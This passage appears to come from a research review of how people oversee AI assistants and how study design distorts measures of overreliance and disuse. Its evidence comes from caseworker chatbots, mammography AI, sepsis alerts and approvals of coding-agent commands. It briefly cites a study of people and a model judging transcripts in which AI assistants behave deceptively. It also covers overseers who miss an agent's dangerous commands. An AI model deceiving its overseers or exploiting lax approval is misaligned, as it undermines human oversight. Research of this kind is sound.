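|---|---|---|
| Topics came from known official errors | Overstated | Understated |
| About half of the questions were unlike daily work | Overstated | Understated |
| Errors were spread evenly over the experts' difficulty labels | Little effect | Probably overstated |
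| Researchers used the most helpful right suggestion and the most plausible wrong one | Overstated | Overstated |

The first two choices made the questions harder than usual, so caseworkers had more mistakes to fix and fewer right answers that a wrong suggestion could change. Spreading the errors evenly probably increased the harm, since a real model is likely to err more on hard questions, where people have fewer right answers to lose. But the experts' labels were a poor guide to what caseworkers found hard. More than half of the "medium" questions were easy or hard for caseworkers, and of the 35 questions with wrong suggestions, 20 were hard for them and only four were easy.

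The table shows how much the difference could matter in an invented caseload. The first two columns of figures are made up, and the last two come from the experiment.

| Questions | Share of caseload | Chatbot's error rate | Gain from right advice | Harm from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 5% | 10.4 points | 45.3 points |
| Medium | 30% | 10% | 25.2 points | 31.7 points |
| Hard | 10% | 30% | 45.3 points | 9.2 points |

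With an overall error rate of 9%, the formula gives a net gain of about 13 points. Applying the same 9% to the average gain and harm over the 35 test questions (34.9 and 19.5 points) would give 30 points. Using the test questions, which are mostly hard, would therefore more than double the chatbot's apparent benefit and make the average loss from its errors look about a third smaller than it is (1.8 points instead of 2.6).

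However, caseworkers might not consult a chatbot about questions they find easy. Gosciak and colleagues expect such tools to be most useful for unfamiliar topics. If they are right, the test should be compared with the questions caseworkers would bring to the chatbot, and it may resemble those questions more closely than it resembles their daily work.

### Questions the AI was unsure about

Researchers can also choose test cases on which the assistant expresses doubt. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) studied whether people and an AI model could oversee AI systems better together than either could alone. They gave GPT-5-mini 1,586 questions on tasks ranging from reading comprehension to recognising deceptive behaviour by an AI assistant, then selected those on which it was least confident. Of the 122 they used for testing, the model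 got 76 wrong, an error rate of 62%, compared with 31% over the full test set.

One group answered these questions without assistance from the model. Another saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

| | Accuracy without the AI's answers | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

When the AI was wrong, participants still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time, which Xu and colleagues interpret as overreliance. But these participants were 5.3 points more accurate than those who had not seen the suggestions, a difference that could be due to chance. The questions were so hard that unaided people got four in five wrong, so there were few correct answers for wrong suggestions to replace. About a fifth of the answers that followed the AI were correct, presumably because its second suggestion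 was sometimes right when its first was not.

Selecting low-confidence questions makes sense if an organisation plans to send only those cases to people, as the researchers envisaged. It is much less useful for studying overseers who review everything, because it leaves out most of the model's confident errors. Those may be the most dangerous errors, since the overseer sees no warning in the output.

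The gap is widest for deception. When the model judged whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. But only 17 of the experiment's 122 questions used such transcripts, and the model was wrong on only three of those questions. The experiment therefore offers almost no evidence on whether people would accept a model's wrong verdict about deception.

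### Which silences to count

Testers of a warning system must also decide which uneventful cases to include. Rein and colleagues faced this problem with the FAA's Conflict Probe. Their data came from engineers who had run the tool on recorded traffic from the Washington and Chicago control centres. Real traffic contains few conflicts because controllers prevent them, so the engineers had shifted flights in time to create more.

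Two aircraft were in conflict if they came within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically at the same time. For Washington, the engineers included every pair that came within 25 miles and 4,000 feet, about 17,000 pairs. They counted a correct rejection when the tool gave no alert for a pair that never came into conflict. The table shows the best result on each measure across all the settings they tried.

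| | Washington | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, counting every correct rejection | 96% | 95% |
| Reliability, counting no correct rejections | 19% | 24% |
| Alerts that were true | 20% | 25% |

The first count put the tool above the team's whole confidence interval for the crossover point (39% to 72%), and the second put it below. Neither count is satisfactory. The first credits the tool for staying silent about aircraft 24 miles apart and 3,000 feet apart in altitude, which would not worry any controller, while the second leaves out the silences that spare controllers a needless check.

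At Washington, there were roughly 110 correct rejections for every true alert. Counting only about seven of them per true alert would put the tool's reliability at 65%, the team's estimate of the crossover point. Defensible choices about how many correct rejections to count can therefore support almost any verdict on the tool.

The number of correct rejections counted also affects how large an improvement looks. With all of them included, better algorithms and settings raised the Washington figure only from 92% to 96%. But the same changes cut the number of false alerts per true alert from about nine to four, which a controller would notice. That ratio does not depend on how many correct rejections the engineers counted, but it does depend on how common conflicts are, and the shifted traffic had more conflicts than real traffic.

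Rein and colleagues recommended asking controllers which pairs matter to them and counting a silence as correct only if a controller learns something useful from it.

### Too many cases of a rare disease

Medical researchers often enrich a test set by including a much larger share of patients with the disease than a clinic would see. This provides enough cases to study but changes what the assistant's output means. In the standard mammogram example from von Felten and colleagues, the hit rate is 80% and the false alarm rate is 10%.

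| | Enriched set, 50% with cancer | Screening, 1% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results that are true | 89% | 7% |
| Negative results that are right | 82% | 99.8% |

Enrichment can make following the assistant's alerts look harmless, because a doctor who accepts every positive result is nearly always right in the enriched set but nearly always wrong in screening. It probably also overstates how many of the assistant's misses a doctor would catch, because people overlook a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The direction of these effects follows from the arithmetic and from experiments on other tasks, but measuring their size requires trials in clinical practice.

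Tests of AI oversight can have the same weakness. The AI assistant was deceptive in 202 (66%) of the 306 transcripts in Xu and colleagues' full set. If deception is much rarer in ordinary use, overseers will expect it less and will probably miss a larger share of it.

An unrealistic mix of diseases can also make sensible caution look like disuse. In an experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 people judged whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with advice from an AI model. Each participant worked with two models, one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and one trained on about 90% dengue cases, so the second diagnosed dengue too often.

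The models were 82% and 73% accurate on new cases, but participants saw 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each. The researchers did this so that any difference in reliance would come from the pattern of errors, not their number.

| | Model with balanced training | Model with mostly dengue in training |
|---|---|---|
| Participants switched to correct advice (relative AI reliance) | 55% | 12% |
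| Participants kept a correct first answer (relative self-reliance) | 58% | 75% |

The researchers concluded that unbalanced training data made it harder for people to rely on the AI appropriately, because many stopped using even its correct advice. But the instructions had described dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe, which gave participants good reason to reject a dengue diagnosis based on ordinary symptoms such as a fever. Dengue was common among the test cases, however, so this caution counted as disuse. The researchers also treated frequent dengue answers as a sign that people were neglecting how rare the disease is, so accepting correct dengue advice counted in a participant's favor on one measure and against them on the other.

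Even the second model's 73% accuracy depends on the disease mix, because dengue, colds and influenza were equally common in its test data. If it recognised every dengue case, it must have been right on only about 60% of colds and influenza. Its overall accuracy would then be about 60% in a country with almost no dengue.

### Errors people would have made anyway

Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of the 22 studies in their review used the simple over-reliance rate, which includes mistakes that people would have made without the assistant. Researchers can measure the assistant's effect by comparing people who use it with a group that works without it.

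*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) included such a control. In the study, 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online research platform judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. They worked alone in some rounds, and in others they saw a verdict from GPT-4, with or without an explanation. The table shows how often participants misjudged the examples that GPT-4 got wrong.

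| | Tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| AI verdict only | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Verdict with highlighted text | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Verdict with written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Verdict with both | 71.8% | 83.9% |

Without the first row, a reader would conclude that the AI misled people on 65% to 84% of its errors. But people were already wrong about more than half of these examples, so the wrong advice added between 14 and 30 points. If *o* is the over-reliance rate and *e* is the share of the same cases that people get wrong alone, the share of right answers that wrong advice spoils is approximately

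(*o* − *e*) ÷ (1 − *e*).

For the verdict without explanations, this gives 30% for tutors and 47% for online participants.

The experiment also shows that a small change in the error rate can matter. GPT-4 was 88% accurate on the full set of examples, but the researchers set its accuracy at 80%. The verdict alone raised tutors' accuracy by 0.7 points and online participants' accuracy by 2.8. Reweighting to the real error rate raises these gains to about 2.3 and 5.3 points.

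Chen and colleagues made two other choices that could affect the results. They made the AI's first five suggestions correct so that participants would not lose confidence in it. People who see an early error are less likely to accept a later one, so this probably increased over-reliance. They also gave participants three false negatives for every false positive. GPT-4's precision and recall in the paper imply that it produces more false positives than false negatives, about 18 to 7, if "positive" means "effective praise" in both places. Overseers respond differently to the two kinds of error, so a realistic test would need to match the ratio between them as well as the total error rate.

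### Long sessions, simulated assistants and novices

Participants in these experiments often make 20 to 50 similar decisions in a row, and may stop thinking carefully. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested this by asking 47 people to each read 50 short biographies and choose the subject's occupation, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The AI made exactly one wrong prediction in every block of five, so the researchers could track over-reliance as the experiment went on.

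According to the fitted line, the share of people who accepted the wrong prediction rose by about 13 percentage points from the first block to the last, and people also spent less time on each task. But splitting the work into ten short sessions, at least an hour apart, did not clearly reduce over-reliance. Participants found so many sessions annoying, so the breaks may not have left them any less tired. Growing trust in the AI, which would also occur at work, could explain the rise too. A long series of test cases probably overstates misuse by someone who consults an assistant once a week, but it may be realistic for someone who reviews its output all day.

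Simulating the assistant can also distort estimates of misuse. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven used a simulation instead of a working AI system. Simulation lets researchers put an error on any case, but it may remove patterns that overseers could learn from a real system. If so, the study overstates misuse. It understates misuse if the invented errors are easier to spot than real ones.

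Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, online participants accepted more wrong verdicts than tutors did and rejected fewer right ones (13.4% against 20.6% when shown only the verdict). If that pattern holds elsewhere, studies of novices overstate misuse by experienced staff and understate their disuse.

### What a study needs to report

To apply a result to their own workplace, readers need the following from the experiment:

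- People's accuracy alone, with right advice and with wrong advice, on the same cases and separately for each type of case.
- How the researchers chose the cases and decided where the errors would fall, and how many responses to wrong advice they recorded.
- What participants knew about the error rate, whether they received feedback, and when the errors occurred.

They also need the assistant's error rate for each type of case in a representative sample of real work, and each type's share of the workload. For a system that raises alerts, they need a clear rule for when the absence of an alert counts as a case in the sample.

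None of this shows whether people would behave the same way when errors are rarer. To find out, researchers have to give different groups different error rates on the same cases. Suppose wrong advice lowers accuracy by 30 points when half of the advice is wrong and by 40 points when a fifth is wrong. A forecast for a 5% error rate should then use at least 40 points, and even that is probably an underestimate.

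## What happens in real work?

Records from real work usually show how often people use an assistant or accept its output, but rarely whether the output was right, so misuse and disuse are hard to count outside the laboratory. Breast cancer screening is a partial exception, because many cancers that both the radiologist and the AI system miss are diagnosed within a few years.

### A chatbot for caseworkers

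Nava's chatbot correctly answered 85% of the questions in Gosciak and colleagues' experiment, and scored between 76% and 82% on the 45-question sets that caseworkers answered. Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe the chatbot's 14-week pilot in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*. During the pilot, 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County had access to the chatbot. It took its answers from sources that Nava had vetted, and linked to them.

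About 65% of the caseworkers used the assistant. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week, and use fell as the pilot went on. Sites that handled clients quickly used it more than sites that managed cases over a long period. The heaviest users worked at sites where staff took part in the training and supported one another.

The evaluation's best-known figure, a 40% improvement in caseworkers' accuracy, comes from the experiment with simulated suggestions. The pilot itself measured use, satisfaction and effort, so its results can't show whether clients got better advice.

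Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) lists five things that slowed or stopped use:

- Some caseworkers checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot that the chatbot existed.
- Some felt they already knew the answer, or could give a client a phone number faster.
- The chatbot could not list nearby shelters, hotlines or agencies.
- Some feared that its rules were out of date and wanted to see when each answer was last updated.
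- Some were used to checking each programme's official website.

None of these is a complaint about a wrong answer from the chatbot. At 85% accuracy, a caseworker who asked 14 questions would get about two wrong answers, and one in ten would get none. Most caseworkers therefore had little chance to learn how reliable the chatbot was. How often they needed it probably affected its use more than its error rate did.

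Some of this isn't disuse, because a caseworker who wants a shelter's address loses nothing by ignoring a chatbot that doesn't have it. Skipping the chatbot because one feels sure of the answer is riskier, since caseworkers without a chatbot got a quarter of even the easy questions wrong in the experiment. The experiment displayed a suggestion beside every question, while caseworkers in the pilot had to think to ask for one. Laboratory measures of disuse leave out the correct advice that people never request.

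### Radiologists shown wrong AI readings

Some of the most alarming figures on misuse come from laboratory studies of mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting what a mammogram shows. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

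| Radiologists | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of the mammograms wrong when the AI had rated them wrongly. The figures compare the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was right with their accuracy when it was wrong, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without the AI.

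A smaller study with a real AI system does include that comparison. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme examined 60 cases without AI, then examined them again with it six weeks later. The system marked suspicious regions and gave each a score. The researchers chose the cases so that the system missed 14 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 healthy women.

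On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell by nearly half, from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also fixed their gaze on slightly fewer points per second in these images. The readers were taking the lack of a flag from the AI as a sign that there was no cancer.

False alarms had the opposite effect. For healthy women the AI had flagged, readers correctly gave the all-clear 21% of the time without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a case that suggests why. Six of ten readers marked something suspicious on a normal mammogram when working alone, but only two did with the AI's help. The AI had marked three regions, with suspicion scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured readers, even though the marks counted as a false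 alarm.

All the readers worked without AI first, so some of the change could come from the order of the two rounds.

In another specialty, false alarms did mislead people. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for weak, bulging blood vessels in brain scans. When the AI falsely flagged one, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63%. The share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

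### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest evidence from real screening supports the opposite conclusion. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading work, which implies that nearly nine in ten mammograms had only one reader.

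| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next round or within two years. Specificity is the share of women without cancer who get a clear result. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval, that screening found, so for AI-supported reading it is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55).

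Sensitivity rose mainly because AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years under standard screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and the trial didn't measure deaths. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes the more hopeful view because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive. It also cites two non-randomised studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18%.

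### Why the results are compatible

The laboratory studies measured what radiologists do when the AI is wrong, whereas the trial measured the average result across all women. The AI gave useful advice about most of the cancers in the trial.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports Norwegian data on the AI version that the Swedish trial used. That version gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening and 45.0% of interval cancers. Weighted by the mix of cancers under standard screening in Sweden, this is roughly three-quarters of all cancers.

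Suppose the AI flags 750 of 1,000 cancers, and readers without AI find 74% of all 1,000. Suppose also that, as in Taib and colleagues' study, readers find 71% of the 250 cancers the AI misses when they work without it and 39% when they work with it.

| Cancers found | Flagged by the AI (750) | Missed by the AI (250) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 562 | 178 | 740 |
| With AI | 705 | 98 | 803 |

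Readers miss 80 more cancers because they rely on the AI when it flags nothing, and they find 143 more because of its flags. The 705 is an assumption, chosen to bring the total close to the trial's 80.5%, so the table shows only that the two results can both be true.

The laboratory studies compared the same readers with and without AI, while the trial compared two ways of organising a screening service. Part of the trial's benefit may come from assigning the second radiologist to the riskiest mammograms, which could help even if each radiologist followed the AI too readily. The laboratory sets also had a much higher share of cancers than ordinary screening, with cancer in 40 of Taib and colleagues' 60 cases.

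AI assistance does not always harm performance in the laboratory. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America describes a study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists were more accurate with AI than without it.

The trial does not show that radiologists resist wrong advice. A radiologist might have noticed some of the 82 interval cancers in the AI group if the AI had not given a low score. To count those cancers, researchers would need to know what the same radiologist would have decided without the AI.

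### Rejected warnings and fading skills

Disuse also occurs in cancer screening. An abstract on Cancer.fr describes a study in which AI replaced the second of two readers, based on the mammograms of 50,000 British women with long-term follow-up. When the AI and the first reader disagreed, specialists decided, as they would in practice. They overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but also some correct warnings about cancers that doctors found only later, between screenings or at the next one.

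Overall, the combination was no worse than two human readers by the study's standard. The follow-up matters because, at the time, a specialist who rejected a correct warning would have seemed to be removing a false alarm.

Using an assistant for a long time may also weaken the skill overseers need to catch its errors. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. They found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in patients could explain some of the fall.

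### Physicians and faulty language-model advice

A language model may propose a whole diagnosis, which takes a radiologist longer to check than a region marked by mammography software. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

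| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After adjustment, the gaps averaged 14 and 18 percentage points over all six cases. If the errors did no harm on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on the other three was about twice as large, or 28 and 37 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice may have been even larger.

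Because the trial had no group without AI advice and no group without training, it can't show whether faulty advice was worse than none or whether the course helped. It does show that faulty advice can still mislead physicians after a 20-hour course.

Wrong advice may have this effect even when people think it comes from a human. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

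Physicians can also gain too little from good advice. In another randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, some with access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have rejected its suggestions, or asked it poor questions and so never seen its best answers, but the trial didn't test either explanation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial in which GPT-4 brought a modest improvement.

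### What an override rate means

Hospitals can easily count how many automated alerts clinicians dismiss, but the count means little without the share of alerts that were false. That share can be large. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, and only 12% of its alerts were true.

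These rates imply roughly the following for 1,000 hospital stays.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 |
| Silence | 44 | 775 |

Suppose clinicians dismissed 159 of the 181 alerts, an override rate of 88%. The rate would be the same whether they dismissed exactly the 159 false alerts, which would be perfect judgement, or dismissed alerts at random and ignored about 19 of the 22 true ones. It also leaves out the 44 patients with sepsis for whom no alert sounded.

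Sánchez suggests that hospitals evaluate override rates as a safety indicator. A sudden change in the rate could indicate a problem, but someone would still have to check patients' records to find out whether the alerts or the clinicians had changed.

### Coding agents

Developers who work with a coding agent oversee both the code it writes and the actions it takes, such as running a command or deleting a file. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. Nobody knows the agents' true error rate in these sessions. The nearest substitute is a language model's rating of how well each session went. This rating was at least 50 out of 100 in 87.5% of sessions.

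The developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in another 45.7%. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the developers' saved changes.

When the agent wrote virtually all of the saved code in a session, 65.0% of its code survived, compared with 55.9% when developers and agents both contributed. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher survival rate could mean either better code or less scrutiny. An automated scanner found about three times as many new security weaknesses per line in the agent-written sessions, which makes the second explanation more plausible. But developers may use agents this way for different kinds of projects, so the comparison is not conclusive.

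Users resist permission requests much less than they resist code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run a command, but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The 97% understates how much they let through, because a quarter of interactive sessions start with these requests turned off.

Developers who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions carelessly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not, perhaps because heavier users both hear of more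 incidents and approve more requests. The sample was not representative, and people may misjudge their own habits.

### How experience changes oversight

Experienced users let agents do more without asking, but also stop them more often. In Anthropic's usage data, new users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. Blockchain News reports that this rises to over 40% by 750 sessions, and that the share of turns users interrupt rises from about 5% to 9%.

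One interpretation is that experienced users have replaced step-by-step approval with watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That could be a good adaptation if most steps are harmless. But it works only for errors that users notice in time, and a deleted database may be unrecoverable by the time they notice.

The higher interruption rate doesn't prove that experienced users watch more closely either. If they set longer tasks, each turn contains more actions and more chances to interrupt. With twice as many actions per turn, users would interrupt nearly twice as many turns even if they watched each action no more closely. People who dislike working with agents may also give up long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group.

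### Why approval rates cannot show misuse

Users who approve 97% of requests may still be careful, because most requests are probably harmless and deserve approval. If 10 out of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a user who approves 970 could have rejected all 10 dangerous ones or approved them all.

| | Careful user | Careless user |
|---|---|---|
| Safe requests approved (of 990) | 970 | 960 |
| Dangerous requests approved (of 10) | 0 | 10 |
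| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

The over-reliance rate is 0% for the first user and 100% for the second. If the first user also began to approve every dangerous request, their approval rate would rise only to 98%. An approval rate becomes a weaker measure of how people handle errors as errors become rarer.

The higher rejection rate for plans is ambiguous for the same reason. People may read plans more carefully, plans may be wrong more often, or plans may prompt users to change their minds about what they want.

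To measure misuse directly, Anthropic had a research vendor replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to approve from the start.

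Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most requests with an automated check. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Still, the experiment includes a set of requests that everyone agrees should have been refused, which the 97% figure lacks.

### Errors that nobody reviews

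Most workplaces review a case only when the overseer and the assistant disagree, or when something visibly goes wrong. If both make the same mistake and nothing visibly goes wrong, the case looks like a success.

Suppose an overseer accepts 950 of an assistant's 1,000 outputs and rejects 50. A reviewer checks the 50 and finds the assistant was wrong on 40 and right on 10. The misuse rate still depends on how many errors are among the 950 accepted outputs, which nobody reviewed.

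| Errors among the 950 accepted outputs | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% | 10 ÷ 950 = 1.1% |
| 100 | 100 ÷ 140 = 71% | 10 ÷ 860 = 1.2% |

The estimate of disuse barely changes, because the reviewer has already seen every rejected output. Reviewing only disagreements can therefore measure disuse quite well but reveal almost nothing about misuse.

How often people later find out whether the AI was right depends on the work. A caseworker who passes on a chatbot's wrong answer may never learn that a client lost benefits because of it. A developer may discover a bug months later without knowing that an agent wrote the faulty line. In breast screening, follow-up reveals many of the cancers that everyone missed, but not those that grow too slowly to appear within two years. It also reveals some that neither the AI nor the radiologist could have caught,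 because they were not yet visible on the mammogram.

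## Can design match reliance to the error rate?

A design can reduce misuse simply by making overseers follow the assistant less often, but they will then also reject more correct advice. A better design helps them tell correct advice from incorrect advice, which reduces misuse or disuse without increasing the other. Few tested measures clearly do this, and most of those reduce disuse more than misuse.

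### Telling overseers how accurate the assistant is

The simplest measure is to tell people how accurate the assistant is, so that they follow it neither too often nor too rarely. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* cites earlier experiments in which people who weren't told an aid's accuracy formed unrealistic expectations of it, while people who were told relied on it more appropriately.

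How appropriately overseers rely on an assistant depends on which accuracy figure they get. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, compared three ways of describing a threat detector to 60 students, who had to keep simulated drones on course while looking for people in the drones' photographs. Students who were told the detector's overall accuracy or its predictive values relied on it more appropriately, and scored higher, than those who were told its hit rate and correct rejection rate. A hit rate is hard to use because the overseer must combine it with the frequency of threats to judge how far to trust an alert.

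People can use an assistant's overall accuracy to decide how often to follow it, but not in which cases. In the earlier example of familiar and odd cases, an overseer who knows only the overall figure can do no better than follow the assistant every time, but could do better with separate figures for the two types.

There is little evidence on whether people use such figures well. Du and colleagues describe an experiment by Bagheri and Jamieson in which people learned that a monitoring system caught slightly under 100% of faults in some contexts and slightly over 50% in others. They did no better than people in an earlier study who had not known this, possibly because the figures were given as hit rates.

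A published figure can also be wrong, or become wrong when the assistant changes. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers told participants that a 75% reliable aid was 90%, 75% or 60% reliable. Those told 90% corrected their estimate after the first day. Those told 60% still underrated the aid at the end, even in the experiment that lasted four days. Yet the groups differed little in how they used the aid.

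That is reassuring only where overseers can see how the advice turns out. A caseworker who never learns which answers were wrong cannot correct an outdated figure. Overstating accuracy is probably the more dangerous mistake, since people in Lijo's model lose more by underestimating the error rate than by overestimating it.

### Showing confidence on each case

Overseers could use confidence ratings to decide when to follow an assistant, provided that its errors are concentrated in the cases it is unsure about. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested this in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024). They had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with an aid that was right 75% of the time. For about half of the students, the aid also gave a confidence rating. It was right on 90% of the missions where it was "highly confident" and 60%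 where it was "somewhat confident", and the students knew these percentages.

| | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence rating | 12% | 27% |
| Confidence rating, all missions | 11% | 28% |
| "Somewhat confident" | 13% | 26% |
| "Highly confident" | 9% | 36% |

A low rating made students reject more advice, both correct and incorrect, and a high rating made them accept more of both. Low ratings therefore reduced misuse but increased disuse, and high ratings did the opposite, so the ratings made no difference overall.

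However, the ratings could only have improved accuracy slightly. On practice missions without the aid, students were right about 83% of the time. If they had ignored the aid when it was somewhat confident and followed it when it was highly confident, they would have been right about 86.5% of the time. With the ratings, they were right about 85% of the time. Ratings could help more where an assistant's confidence better distinguishes its good advice from its bad.

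*Transparent systems, opaque results* reports a similar failure in a ship-steering task with 56 students. Students who saw confidence figures accepted 61% of the wrong advice, while those who did not see them accepted 51%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The displayed figures ranged only from 65% to 80%, although the advice was right 59% of the time on the hardest problems and always right on the easiest. Participants therefore had no way to know that the advice with the highest confidence figures was never wrong.

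In an older experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, summarised by Tatasciore and colleagues, pilots accepted wrong advice about ice on their aircraft less often when they could see the system's current confidence. But many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

### Graded alarms

A graded alarm shows how confident the system is in its alert, for example by adding "warning" and "possibly safe" to "danger" and "safe". Some experiments have found that people respond better to graded alarms than to yes-or-no ones. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) found that the benefit may depend on how accurate the system is, but the study had only 18 participants, six at each level of reliability.

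Participants looked for knives, guns and other forbidden items in X-ray images of baggage, 30% of which contained one. At 70% and 80% reliability, the yes-or-no alarm and the graded alarm did not differ significantly. At 90%, people with the yes-or-no alarm had a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 2.8, slightly better than the system's own 2.56, while people with the graded alarm had a sensitivity of 1.87.

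The graded alarm gave people more information, so the drop is surprising. At 90% reliability, 89% of bags marked "danger" contained a forbidden item, compared with 43% of those marked "warning", 22% of those marked "possibly safe" and 2% of those marked "safe". Anyone who treated "danger" and "warning" as a yes and the other two messages as a no would have matched the system's accuracy. People who did worse must have overridden good advice, perhaps because the less certain messages made them doubt a system that was usually right.

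With six people in the group, one or two could have produced most of the effect. Zhou also excluded a participant for being less accurate than the system, which could have hidden some disuse.

### Explanations and evidence

In the vehicle tasks, explanations mainly reduced disuse, although they are meant to reduce misuse too by letting people check the assistant's reasoning. When students in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment could see how the aid had calculated its scores, they rejected 9% of correct advice instead of 14% and decided about a second faster. They accepted wrong advice about as often with the explanation as without it (27% against 28%).

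Gegoff and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they varied reliability. With less detail, people used correct advice from a 65% reliable recommender less well than correct advice from a 90% reliable one, but more detail removed this difference. It did not help people catch the 90% reliable recommender's errors. They rejected 65% of its wrong advice with the extra detail and 67% without it.

The gain may not come entirely from reduced disuse. Participants scored a success only if they accepted the right plan and correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate. Choosing the right plan but overlooking a harmless miscalculation therefore counted as a failure.

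The asymmetry may arise partly because many errors were omissions. If the recommender had not accounted for a thunderstorm, the storm's symbol was missing from the chart, and a missing symbol is easy to overlook. People can quickly confirm from a complete chart that the advice is sound.

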